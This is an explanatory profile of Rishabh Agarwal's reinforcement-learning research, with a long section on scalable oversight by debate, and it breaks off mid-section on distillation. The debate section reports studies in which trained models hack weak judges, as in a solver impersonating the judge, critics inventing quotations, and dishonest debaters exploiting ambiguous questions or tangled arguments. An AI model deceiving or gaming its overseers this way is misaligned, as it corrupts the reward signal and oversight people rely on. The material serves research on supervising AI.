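# Rishabh Agarwal on reinforcement learning for language models and oversight by debate

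## Agarwal's career and his early work on reinforcement learning

Rishabh Agarwal is a computer scientist who works on reinforcement learning (RL), a kind of machine learning in which a system improves through rewards for the outcomes of its actions. He began with agents that play video games. Since about 2023 he has worked mostly on large language models, studying how a model can learn from its own answers and how a program or a second model can check them. He also co-wrote, with ten others, a 2024 study of debate that tested whether a weak language model can judge stronger ones. This work is relevant to supervising AI because RL strengthens whatever behaviour is rewarded. If the scorer cannot tell a right answer from a persuasive wrong one, training can produce persuasive wrong answers. This problem grows as models' knowledge exceeds that of the people or programs scoring them.

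Agarwal earned a degree in computer science and engineering at IIT Bombay and then spent a year in Geoffrey Hinton's team at Google Brain in Toronto, according to his Mila profile, *Rishabh Agarwal*. He joined Google Brain in 2018, according to Storyboard18's *Who is Rishabh Agarwal, the IIT Bombay grad who exited Meta* (2025). He later worked in its Montréal group and completed a PhD at Mila, the Quebec AI institute, under Aaron Courville and Marc Bellemare. He then moved to Google DeepMind, where he began working on language models, and in April 2025 to Meta. On 25 August 2025 he announced that he was leaving Meta, and he joined Periodic Labs, a start-up that aims to build AI for discoveries in physics and chemistry, according to OODA Loop's *Top A.I. Researchers Leave OpenAI, Google and Meta for New Start-Up*. His academic profiles still list him at DeepMind. ML Anthology's *Agarwal, Rishabh*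 lists 67 publications. He wrote the papers discussed below with colleagues.

### Basic terms, with one maths question

Suppose someone asks a language model for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 20, which is 210. The model writes its solution one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token before each choice. Those probabilities are its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions. For an agent playing an Atari game, the actions are joystick moves, and the policy gives each move a probability based on what is on the screen.

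The reward is a number that scores the attempt, here perhaps 1 for a solution that ends in 210 and 0 for anything else. A value function predicts the reward still to come from a given point. If the model has written "ten pairs, each adding up to 21", a good value function might return 0.95. After "each adding up to 20" it should return something close to zero. A Q-value is the same sort of prediction for one particular action in one particular state. Much of Agarwal's early work uses Q-learning, an algorithm that repeatedly moves its estimate Q(s, a), for action a in state s, towards the target

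r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the state that follows, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and γ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The target contains the network's own guess about the future, so errors in that guess can feed back into training.

On-policy learning trains a model on solutions it has just written, while off-policy learning uses solutions from elsewhere, such as an earlier version of the model or a different model. Q-learning can work off-policy because its target doesn't depend on how the action was chosen. Off-policy learning is attractive because reusing old data takes little compute. But these solutions may not contain the mistakes that the current model makes, in which case training on them does nothing to correct those mistakes.

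The reward can come from a few lines of code that compare the model's final number with 210. Researchers call this a verifiable reward, and a verifier is any program or trained model that scores whether an answer is correct. For tasks with no such check, such as writing a condolence letter, the reward can come from RL from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model trains on the reward model's scores. Both kinds of reward are proxies for the quality of a response. A solution with two errors that cancel out still ends in 210, and a reward model can favour an answer that only looked right to the people whose choices trained it.

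### Measuring progress with a handful of runs

Deep RL, which combines RL with neural networks, is noisy. If a researcher trains the same algorithm twice on the same game, differences in the starting weights, exploratory moves and behaviour of the graphics processors can lead to quite different scores. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) argued in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that the field was mostly ignoring this variation. Researchers commonly trained an algorithm only three to ten times per game, because five runs on each of the 50-odd games in the standard Atari suite take more than 1,000 days of GPU time. They then published a single mean or median without indicating how much it might change if they repeated the experiment. The paper won an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

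The paper's case study is Atari 100k, a benchmark that allows an algorithm only 100,000 steps, or two to three hours of play, on each of 26 games. Scores are scaled so that a random player gets 0 and an average human gets 1. Most published results on the benchmark used three or five runs. Agarwal and colleagues trained each of five influential algorithms 100 times on every game. They then drew many small random samples from those runs to see what a laboratory with a smaller budget might have reported. With some additional checks, the study took 18,200 training runs and between 2,400 and 3,600 GPU days.

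Many of the published medians were well above or below what the same algorithm would score on average. The algorithm DER may be better than OTR, although the published figures rank OTR higher. The median is also biased when there are few runs, because the median of noisy averages generally differs from the median of the true averages. For an algorithm named SPR, going from 5 runs to 100 shifted the expected median by 0.03, about 36% of SPR's average advantage over a competitor. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that Atari 100k requires closer to 50–100 runs, rather than the 20 or 30 commonly thought to be enough in the field. When they artificially raised one set of SPR scores by 25%, they needed 25 runs to establish the improvement using the median, and 100 runs when the increase was only 10%.

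Part of the trouble came from how results were scored, not from chance. The researchers behind an algorithm called CURL had reported its best result from ten evaluations during training, whereas the usual practice is to report performance at the end. When Agarwal and colleagues used the same generous method for DER, a baseline that CURL was supposed to have beaten, DER scored far above CURL's published results. This is perhaps the more embarrassing finding, since extra runs would not have fixed the problem.

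Since few laboratories can afford 100 runs, the paper recommends ways to report results from ten or fewer. The first is a stratified bootstrap confidence interval. For an algorithm with ten runs on each of 26 games, the method draws ten scores at random from each game's ten, returning each score after drawing it, so that some can appear more than once and others not at all. It then computes the overall score from the resulting 260. It repeats this 50,000 times and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the overall scores. In tests on DER, whose true score the team could approximate from 200 runs, the intervals were good with ten runs per game but too narrow with three. These intervals reflect only random variation between training runs. When the team also resampled the games, to estimate how an algorithm might do on a different set of tasks, the intervals became much wider.

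The second remedy is the interquartile mean (IQM): pool the scores from all runs and games, discard the lowest quarter and the highest quarter, and average the rest. An invented example shows how it behaves. Take eight scores:

0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 1.2, 1.3, 8.0

The mean of the eight scores is 1.5, which is higher than seven of them because the single 8.0 pulls it up. The median is 0.45, halfway between 0.4 and 0.5. The IQM drops 0.1, 0.2, 1.3 and 8.0, then averages 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 1.2 to get 0.6. If the 8.0 rose to 80, the mean would jump to 10.5, while the median and the IQM would not change. If instead the three lowest scores fell to zero, the agent would fail completely in three cases out of eight. The median would still be 0.45, but the IQM would fall to 0.525.

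On the Atari data, the IQM had much narrower confidence intervals than the median and far less bias. For SPR, the IQM shifted by 0.006 between 3 runs and 100, while the median shifted by 0.05. However, progress only on the hardest games, those in the bottom quarter, doesn't raise the IQM. Agarwal and colleagues accept that no single number suffices and that the ranking of algorithms can change with the metric. They therefore recommend also plotting the whole distribution of scores and reporting measures such as the average shortfall from human level. They packaged these tools in an open-source Python library, rliable, and released the individual runs.

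The team then applied the same tools to other benchmarks. On the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated movement tasks, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they were supposed to improve on. On Procgen, a suite of 16 game-like tasks, several claimed improvements had only a 50–70% chance of being better on a randomly chosen task, and one had a 40–50% chance. This probability ignores the size of a gain, so a low value doesn't prove that an algorithm is useless, but it does show that some of the claims were based on weak evidence.

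Researchers have a reason to avoid more careful statistics, because these tend to produce more modest claims. Agarwal discussed this problem and the paper's reception in an interview of 14 February 2022 with the podcast TWIML AI, *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2022). The paper argues that good science ought to be incentive enough, but that conferences and reviewers could also demand the rigour. Agarwal gave a University of Alberta seminar that July the blunter title "How to Avoid Fooling Ourselves in Deep RL research", as listed in Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2022* (2022). *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) still uses the paper's rliable tool, with the IQM and 95% bootstrap intervals as its main measure.

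### Learning from logged data and from earlier agents

Those runs are expensive largely because each experiment gathers fresh experience. In offline RL, the algorithm instead learns from a fixed log and never plays the game during training. It may come to overrate a move that the log does not contain, and it gets no new experience to correct the error. *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi, 2019) disputed reports from several research groups that standard off-policy algorithms fail in this setting. Agarwal and his colleagues trained DQN, the Q-learning agent that had made Atari a standard test, five times on each of 60 games and saved everything it experienced, about 50 million steps per run. They then trained other agents on the logs alone. On a scale where random play is 0% and the fully trained original agent is 100%, DQN trained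 on the logs reached a median of 83.4%. A more recent algorithm, QR-DQN, reached 118.9%. The team's own method, Random Ensemble Mixture, which keeps many Q-value estimates and trains a new random weighted average of them at each step, reached 123.8% and beat the original agent on 49 of the 60 games. The gap between the top two is a point estimate based on medians from five runs, the kind of comparison Agarwal would warn against two years later. The broader result, that standard algorithms can learn well offline, looks more reliable, but it depends on the data. The logs cover the original agent's whole training, from poor early play to competence, whereas many of the studies that reported failure used logs from a single policy. In tests on five games, a random tenth of the data was roughly enough to match the original agent, but performance collapsed with 1%. The agents also got worse if training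 went on too long, and the team chose when to stop by testing them in the live game, which a truly offline learner could not do.

In *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) addressed another form of waste, the practice of training every new agent from scratch. Agarwal led the project from start to finish and ran most of the experiments, after Bellemare challenged him to find a way of continually improving an existing agent. The main experiment gives a new Q-learning student an older, imperfect teacher. In the team's method, QDagger, the student first trains on the teacher's logged data, then plays for itself while an extra term in its training objective pulls its choices towards the teacher's. The term fades to zero so that the student can surpass the teacher. On ten Atari games, the teacher had trained for 400 million frames and the student got 10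 million. QDagger was the only method tested that surpassed the teacher within that budget, and it did so in 75% of runs; a student without a teacher reached an interquartile mean of about 0.39 of the teacher's score. The advantage was smaller elsewhere. On a simulated running task, the reincarnated agent learned faster but ended up level with one trained from scratch. In a simulator for steering stratospheric balloons, one reincarnated agent beat its teacher, but continuing to train the teacher worked better still. Agarwal and colleagues also found that two teachers with similar scores produced students of different quality, and they warned that a student might inherit its teacher's biases. Reproducing such an agent from scratch also means reproducing its predecessors, which could take more computation than the method saves. They reply that language and vision researchers already build on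 pretrained models that almost nobody retrains.

### Making value-based RL scale

Larger networks and longer training had brought steady gains elsewhere in machine learning, but Q-learning often got worse with more of either. *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which Agarwal wrote with Aviral Kumar, Dibya Ghosh and Sergey Levine, attributes part of this problem to the target in the formula above. As a network trains towards its own earlier guesses, its internal features carry less and less independent information (their rank drops), and its performance falls. Controlling this drop in rank improved the results. For *Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales And Generalizes* (2023), the team used wider networks, normalised features and a loss function that treats value prediction as sorting returns into bins. They trained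 one policy on 40 Atari games to near-human performance, with networks of up to 100 million parameters and logged play that averaged only 51% of human level. Agarwal sums up the method as making RL training look more like supervised learning. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023) returned to Atari 100k and reached super-human scores with the benchmark's two to three hours of play, mainly by enlarging the value network. *Stop Regressing* (2024), which Agarwal lists beside the name of his former mentee Jesse Farebrother, is about training value functions by classification instead of regression, which is close to the binning idea in the multi-task work.

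Outside this line of work, Agarwal co-wrote *Neural Additive Models* (2021), on neural networks that stay interpretable by treating each input feature separately. He also co-wrote several papers on how RL agents represent their observations, including *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings* (2021) and *Proto-Value Networks* (2023).

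## Debate and consultancy with a weaker model as judge

An Atari game supplies its own score, but a language model's answers may be too hard for people to mark reliably. Scalable oversight is the study of methods that let weaker supervisors give accurate training signals to stronger AI systems. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed one such method, debate, in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge picks the winner, which gets the reward.

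Agarwal took part in a large test of the idea, reported in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024). He is the seventh of eleven authors, all then at Google DeepMind, and Zachary Kenton and Noah Siegel are equal first authors. The post presenting the paper on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, lists seven authors and does not include Agarwal (zac_kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024). The paper's conclusions are joint, so they are not evidence of Agarwal's personal opinion of debate.

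### Why debate might work

The argument assumes two debaters of about equal ability, so that if one makes a mistake or lies, the other can spot it. The judge can be much weaker, because it only has to follow the dispute down to something small enough to check, not solve the whole problem. If one debater defends a 40-step proof with an error in step 23, the opponent can point to that step, and the judge only has to check it. The next premise, perhaps the most doubtful, is that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If so, debaters who train against an equal for long enough should find that honesty wins. The hope is that at every Nash equilibrium of the game, where neither debater can gain by changing strategy alone, both tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

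Irving and his colleagues proved an idealised version of this. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to a modest (polynomial) amount of computing can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes problems believed to be far beyond such a judge alone. Real debaters don't play perfectly, and the theory predicts accurate supervision only once training has converged.

### The 2024 experiment

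Earlier studies of debate between language models had mostly used QuALITY, a set of questions about short stories, and had hidden the story from the judge. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) conducted the closest predecessor, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They found that judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, and that accuracy rose as the debaters became more persuasive. A stronger judge reached 75.6% accuracy with debate, compared with 92.5% for a judge that could read the story. But when the story is hidden, debate partly tests how well the debaters quote it. Kenton and colleagues point out that in this earlier study, verified quotations alone seemed to help judges more than quotations combined with arguments.

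Kenton and colleagues therefore wanted tasks on which the stronger model's advantage was skill rather than access to a document. They used nine tasks with 128 questions each and made about 5 million calls to language models. Each question had one right answer and one wrong answer. Three tasks were extractive, meaning that the debaters had an article and the judge did not: QuALITY, BoolQ (questions about Wikipedia articles), and a version of the graduate-level science test GPQA in which an expert's explanation served as the article. A program marked whether each passage a debater quoted appeared in the text. Five tasks were closed, meaning that there was no article and everyone saw the same question. These covered general knowledge (MMLU), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), formal logic (PrOntoQA), GPQA without the explanations, and school maths problems (GSM8K). The ninth task, MMMU, was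 multimodal, with college-level questions that include images.

The GSM8K task was built using a method from a paper Agarwal led on many-shot learning, which puts a large number of worked examples in a model's prompt. A model wrote 32 short programs for each problem, and the researchers ran them. They used a program that produced the known answer as the right option and one that produced something else as the wrong option.

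The researchers compared six protocols. In the two direct question answering protocols, the judge answers without help from a stronger model, in one case with the article and in the other without it. In assigned consultancy, the experimenters give a consultant an answer to defend, which is wrong half the time, and the judge questions the consultant before deciding. In assigned debate, they give two debaters opposite answers, and the judge reads the exchange. In the open versions, the consultant or one of the debaters (the protagonist) defends the answer it would have given itself, and in open debate the other debater must oppose that answer.

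In the main experiments, Gemini Pro 1.5 played every consultant and debater. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5. Debates ran for three rounds, with at most 150 words per turn. Each debater wrote four drafts and submitted the one that Pro 1.5 rated most persuasive.

### Results with assigned answers

Debate beat assigned consultancy on all three types of task, but it compared much less favorably with direct answering. On extractive tasks, three of the four judges were more accurate with debate than when they answered without the article, while Gemma 7B, the weakest, did no better. Every judge did best when it could read the article, so a weak model should read the source if it can, and a debate between two stronger models is a poor substitute.

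On closed tasks, debate gave a small advantage over direct answering with GPT-3.5 as judge (p = 0.037) and no statistically significant advantage with Pro 1.0 (p = 0.1). Gemma 7B and Pro 1.5 did worse with debate. Kenton and colleagues regard GPT-3.5 and Pro 1.0 as the most informative cases, since Gemma 7B may be too weak to benefit from any protocol and Pro 1.5 was as strong as the debaters. The GPT-3.5 result would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for testing four judges, which requires a p-value below 0.0125. On the single multimodal task, where only Pro 1.5 could act as judge, debate and direct answering did not differ significantly (p = 0.11).

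The researchers then varied the set-up, but five of the changes had no significant effect on accuracy: cutting debates from three rounds to one, using a debater's first draft instead of the most persuasive of four, showing the judge six worked examples, letting the second speaker reply to the first within a round, and judging each question twice with the answers swapped. Asking the judge to reason step by step either changed nothing or made it less accurate, perhaps because it then ignored better reasoning from the debaters. Kenton and colleagues call the results for rounds and drafts mildly negative for debate. Debaters should be using later rounds to expose each other's errors, and picking the most persuasive draft is a simple substitute for training debaters to win.

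To find out whether better debaters lead to better judgments, the team matched five debaters against one another and gave each an Elo rating, the kind of score used in chess. If debaters i and j have ratings E(i) and E(j), the expected share of debates that i wins is

1 / (1 + 10^((E(j) − E(i)) / 500))

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 61% of the time. Every debater had a higher rating when defending the right answer, which supports the premise that truth has an advantage. On extractive tasks, higher-rated debaters also made the judge more accurate. On closed tasks there was little difference between debaters, and the advantage of truth did not clearly grow with skill. Overall, the link between Elo and judge accuracy was weaker than Khan and colleagues had found. In a debate experiment modelled on this one, *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues (2025) found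 that more capable judges did better, while more capable dishonest debaters did not become more successful.

Kenton and colleagues also read 24 debates in which the Pro 1.5 judge had chosen wrongly, 12 from PrOntoQA and 12 from TruthfulQA. In 11 of the PrOntoQA debates, the judge made a logical error, often after the honest debater had correctly identified the flaw in the other side's argument. This is a problem for the theory, which assumes that the judge can at least check a flaw once someone has pointed it out. The TruthfulQA failures were more varied. Six questions were ambiguous, and the dishonest debater won by choosing a convenient reading. In two debates the honest debater argued badly, and in another two the judge overlooked part of the question. In one of the remaining two, the judge made a logical error, and in the other, the question was impossible to settle without outside information.

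### When the adviser chooses its answer

In practice nobody would order an adviser to defend the wrong answer half the time. The open protocols are closer to what a developer might use, and a worked example shows what they measure. Suppose that an adviser chooses the right answer 84% of the time, which is how often Pro 1.5 did so on the closed tasks. The other numbers here are invented. In open consultancy, the judge agrees with the adviser 90% of the time, whether the adviser is right or wrong. The judge's accuracy is then

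0.84 × 0.9 + 0.16 × 0.1 = 0.772

or 77.2%, but the judge catches only 10% of the adviser's errors. In open debate, an opponent attacks the adviser's answer. Say the judge is now right 80% of the time when the adviser is right, and 50% of the time when it is wrong:

0.84 × 0.8 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.752

The second judge is slightly less accurate, at 75.2%, but it catches half the errors. It is more useful for training because it rewards right answers 80% of the time and wrong ones 50% of the time. The first judge rewards both equally often, so its verdicts would not push the adviser towards right answers.

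In general, consultants convinced judges about equally well whether or not they had chosen the correct answer. In open debate, judges did somewhat worse than in open consultancy when the protagonist was right and much better when it was wrong. Total accuracy was higher with open consultancy on extractive tasks, while on closed and multimodal tasks the two protocols were about equal for the strongest judge. However, the researchers got these results by reusing the assigned debates and consultancies, keeping those in which the assigned answer matched the one that Pro 1.5 gave when asked directly, so no model chose a side during the conversations.

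Fabien Roger, who had proposed open consultancy, raised a different objection in the forum discussion of *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. He sees the protocol as a way to find out what a model believes, and thinks one should then simply trust the consultant. In the example above, that would give 84% accuracy, better than either judge. The authors replied that they cared about the feedback a consultant would get in training, which comes from the judge's verdict. Roger's comments also prompted them to look for bugs and correct the paper. He also asked whether a consultant trained to be convincing, and free to choose its side, would eventually argue for answers it considers wrong because they are easier to defend. The paper's experiments cannot answer this because they involve no training.

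### Is consultancy a fair baseline?

Kenton and colleagues concede that assigned consultancy is probably a weak baseline, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. They write that the evidence for debate would be strong if it clearly beat direct answering without the article, or even matched direct answering with it, but they saw neither result. They remained optimistic because debate is meant for training, and they had tested it only on models that were not trained to debate. They also thought some training as judges might help, since the judge models had far more practice at answering questions than at judging arguments.

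The second reply has some support. In *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) trained a weak model on correct labels, with a stronger model's debate arguments as extra context. They then used the weak model's labels to train the strong one and got better results on a standard set of language tasks, but their method needs correct labels to begin with.

Debate's lead over consultancy shrinks when the consultancy baseline is stronger. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) again used short stories hidden from the judge. Judges were right 68% of the time with a single consultant. Averaging the judge's verdicts on two separate consultants, one for each answer, raised this to 72%. Showing the judge both consultants' speeches together raised it to 75%, and debate reached 77%. The two consultants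 never saw each other's arguments, so most of debate's advantage here seems to come from the judge hearing both sides, and very little from refutation. One-round debates were also as useful as two-round ones, much as in the 2024 DeepMind experiment.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used open consultancy as their baseline in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, and hid nothing from the judge. A stronger model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. On three of five pairings of debater and judge, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on macro-F1, a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Most of the gain came from judges no longer accepting wrong solutions. On the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right from wrong, and debate made no difference.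 Five pairings are too few to establish that debate helps only when the critic is better at this than the judge, and Elasky and colleagues warn that the pattern does not transfer neatly to debates with assigned sides. But it would explain why the Pro 1.5 judge gained nothing from debaters of its own strength.

It is also unclear how far these results apply outside debate. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that existing debate experiments do not generalise to other protocols.

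### Human judges

The 2024 experiment used weak models in place of people. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They recruited 507 participants for five experiments in which Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technological topics. About half the participants started with a false general belief about their topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. The debate group began below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of its gain may be a return to chance. After reading, the debate group was about nine points more accurate than the consultancy group. Combining several people's verdicts, weighted by their confidence, gave 65.3% accuracy, and letting people discuss the question after the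 debate did not improve accuracy.

Model judges benefited much less from the same debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0% (p = 0.068), and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Weak models may therefore be poor substitutes for people, and the 2024 results could understate how much debate would help a human judge. The results could also overstate it if future debaters become much better at manipulating people, which no experiment with current models can rule out.

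### Training the debaters

Arnesen and colleagues were the first to show that training models to win debates can make judges more accurate. They had a small Llama 3 model debate copies of itself and trained it to favour the speeches that their judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo, rated more convincing. Judge accuracy rose by 4 points, although the training never used the correct answers. Training a consultant to persuade the same judge did not improve its accuracy. The trained debater quoted almost twice as much of the story as before, while the consultant quoted less and repeated itself more.

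In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) used RL on harder problems, taken from maths competitions. They trained one model both to solve the problems and to criticise the solutions, with a weaker model as judge. Solutions became more accurate than with consultancy, but the judge became less reliable. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. In one version, the critic first agreed with the solution and then denounced it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer answer. These results come from a single run of each protocol.

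The main successor to the 2024 paper is *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), which Agarwal did not co-write. RLAIF is RL from AI feedback, in which a model supplies the reward. The researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to solve maths problems and used the smaller Flash Lite, which they left unchanged, to judge its answers. The judge voted eight times on each solution, either for the solver or for a critic. If the solver won six votes, it received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. The researchers knew the true answers but used them only to measure progress.

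Without a critic, the solver's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. It took to inserting remarks that impersonated the judge, and did so in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy held near its peak. The peak itself was only slightly higher, at 74.7% against 72.6%. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate recovered about 45% of the gap:

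(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

That fraction is based on three runs without a critic, four with a critic, and one with the true answers. The lasting accuracy is the more useful result, because a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

The researchers had to restrict the critic to get this result. In early experiments it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, so they limited it to 150 words. They think that without such measures, a hacked judge is probably the default outcome of debate training. When they deliberately weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and errors, but letting the solver respond with a rebuttal made the judge more reliable. This is some evidence that refutation matters after all, at least when the judge is weak and the debaters are trained.

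Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of N optimization* (2026) imitated training by sampling many solutions and critiques and favouring those that won. Adding a critic improved the accuracy of the selected solutions, but selecting for better critics made no detectable difference.

Kenton and colleagues had also noted in 2024 that their debaters had already been trained to be honest, which may have handicapped whichever one had to defend a falsehood. The 2026 team instructed the solver to give wrong answers, and RL overrode the instruction. They call this a relatively mild test, since a prompt to be dishonest is easier to overcome than dishonesty learned in training.

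### Arguments too tangled to refute

A more skilful dishonest debater could break a false claim into many smaller ones, at least one of which must be false, so that neither side can work out which. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it arose in early experiments with human debaters. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) presents a protocol designed to deal with it. A prover divides its claim into subclaims, and an estimator gives the probability that each is true, without having to locate the hidden flaw. If the estimator gives three subclaims 0.9, 0.6 and 0.95, the prover might say that 0.6 is too low and continue the debate on that subclaim. For an honest prover to win, its argument must be stable, meaning that small changes in these probabilities do not overturn the conclusion. Without stability, the protocol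 may fail to confirm true claims, but an honest estimator can still defeat false ones.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train this protocol using Llama-3.2-1B on QuALITY questions. The models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the strategies rewarded in theory and those that gradual training can find. They also argue that scale alone does not explain the failure, though that is hard to establish with such a small model.

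In the forum discussion of the 2024 paper, one commenter questioned whether anyone should be doing this research, arguing that debate might fix the visible failures and leave deeper ones, and that developers who trusted it would then take risks they would otherwise have avoided. A defender of the work replied that the same reasoning would count against most safety measures in other fields, including seat belts, which reduced harm even though people could respond by driving less carefully. The commenter answered that AI is too different for such comparisons to be very informative. The defender also thought it unrealistic to expect much stronger safety measures in time, while the commenter worried that governments would take the laboratories' interest in debate as a sign that it was enough.

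## Learning from self-generated answers and training models to check them

In most of his research on language models, Agarwal studies how much a model can learn from its own attempts at training problems with known answers, an easier case than the one debate addresses. In one such problem, adapted from the school maths test GSM8K, Tim cancels a cable package that costs $60 a month. He subscribes to Netflix for $10 and to a bundle of Hulu and Disney Plus, which takes 20% off their usual price of $10 each. How much does he save a month?

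The bundle costs $16, so Tim pays $26 and saves $34. One language model missed the word "each", priced the bundle at $8 and answered that he saves $42. The methods below differ mainly in how they use wrong answers like this one. Most of the experiments date from 2023 and 2024, and current models score far higher on the same benchmarks, so the comparisons between methods matter more than the scores.

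### Keeping the answers that pass

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) tested perhaps the simplest approach, ReST-EM, in *Beyond Human Data*. Agarwal was one of three joint lead authors and was responsible for the writing, the evaluations and the distillation experiments. The model writes 32 solutions to each maths problem, and a program keeps those with the right final answer. At most ten per problem go into the training set, so that easy problems don't dominate it. If 12 of the 32 solutions to Tim's problem end in the correct answer, 34, ten of them become training data, and those that end in 42 are discarded. The researchers fine-tune the original model on the training set, and the improved model writes the solutions for the next round.

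The "EM" stands for expectation-maximisation, a standard technique for fitting a model when part of the data is hidden. Here the hidden part is the solution y that leads from a problem x to a correct answer. Let O = 1 stand for success. The model's chance of success is a sum over every possible solution, which nobody can compute, so the method raises a lower bound on its logarithm instead:

log p(O = 1 | x) ≥ E[log p(O = 1 | x, y)] − KL(q ‖ p)

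On the right, p is the model's distribution over solutions, q is any other distribution over them, E averages over solutions drawn from q, and KL measures how far q is from p. The expectation step holds the model fixed and chooses the q that maximises the bound. This q is proportional to r(x, y) p(y | x), where r is the reward. When rewards are 0 or 1, it is the model's own distribution with the wrong solutions removed. If a model writes one correct solution with probability 0.3, another with probability 0.1, and is otherwise wrong, q gives them 0.75 and 0.25. Sampling solutions from the model and discarding the wrong ones draws from q. The maximisation step holds q fixed and adjusts the model to maximise the average of r(x, y) log p(y | x), which is ordinary fine-tuning on the remaining solutions.

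Neither step can lower the bound if both are exact, but this guarantee covers only the training problems. It also doesn't help with a problem the model never solves, because there are no correct solutions to keep. ReST-EM collects each batch of solutions from a frozen model. For large networks, this takes less compute than the constant resampling of standard RL, but it leaves the data slightly off-policy.

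The team applied ReST-EM to Google's PaLM 2 models, using 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset and 2,342 introductory coding tasks from APPS. Test accuracy on MATH rose by 5.94 points for a small model and 6.34 for the largest, and on APPS by 5.6 and 6.4 points. Fine-tuning on human-written solutions helped considerably less. Part of this difference is due to quantity, because the model can supply ten correct solutions to a problem for which the dataset has one. To control for this, the team used about 5,000 problems with one solution each, written by either a person or the model, and training on the model's solutions still produced better results. Singh and colleagues suspect that this is because its own solutions are closer to what the model would write anyway.

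More rounds brought diminishing returns. Accuracy on the training problems kept rising, but on MATH most of the improvement in test accuracy came in the first round, and on APPS the second round made test results worse. APPS has about a third as many problems, which probably made overfitting easier. Repetition does seem to help a little on MATH, where three rounds took the largest model to 41.9%, compared with 40.3% for a single round with three times as many solutions. In a related experiment, training on 4,000 problems gave slightly worse results than training on 2,000, but the team lacked the resources to repeat the runs and measure the noise.

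The team also tried showing the model the correct answer and asking for a solution that reaches it, a technique from an earlier method called STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner). This produced many more solutions with the right answer but wrong reasoning, so ReST-EM does not use it.

*AdaSTaR* (2025) groups ReST-EM with several later variants of STaR, some of which keep training the latest model in each round instead of returning to the original. Singh's team had compared the two approaches and found similar results on APPS, but returning to the original model worked much better on HumanEval, a second coding test. Developers of reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 have since turned to full RL with verifiable rewards.

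Agarwal's work on many-shot learning found that model-written examples can also beat human-written ones in a prompt. *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*, which Agarwal co-wrote, found that for a fixed computing budget, many solutions from a weaker model can be better training data than fewer solutions from a stronger one.

### Feedback on every token

ReST-EM learns only whether each solution passed, which is one bit of information. Distillation provides far more, because the student learns to match the probabilities a teacher model gives to every possible next token. The student usually trains on a fixed set of texts written by people or by the teacher, but in use it continues its own text. If the bundle always costs $16 in the training texts and the student writes "$8", it is then continuing a text unlike any it trained on, so one early mistake can lead to others.

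Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) proposed Generalized Knowledge Distillation (GKD) as a remedy in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*. The student writes its own solution, and the teacher supplies its probabilities for the next token at each point. Suppose that after "the bundle costs $" the student gives "8" a probability of 0.7 and "16" a probability of 0.2, while the teacher gives them 0.05 and 0.9. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at the point where the student went wrong. Feedback on later tokens may be less useful, since a teacher continuing from "$8" might well give a high probability to 10 + 8 = 18.

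The loss combines fixed texts with the student's own:

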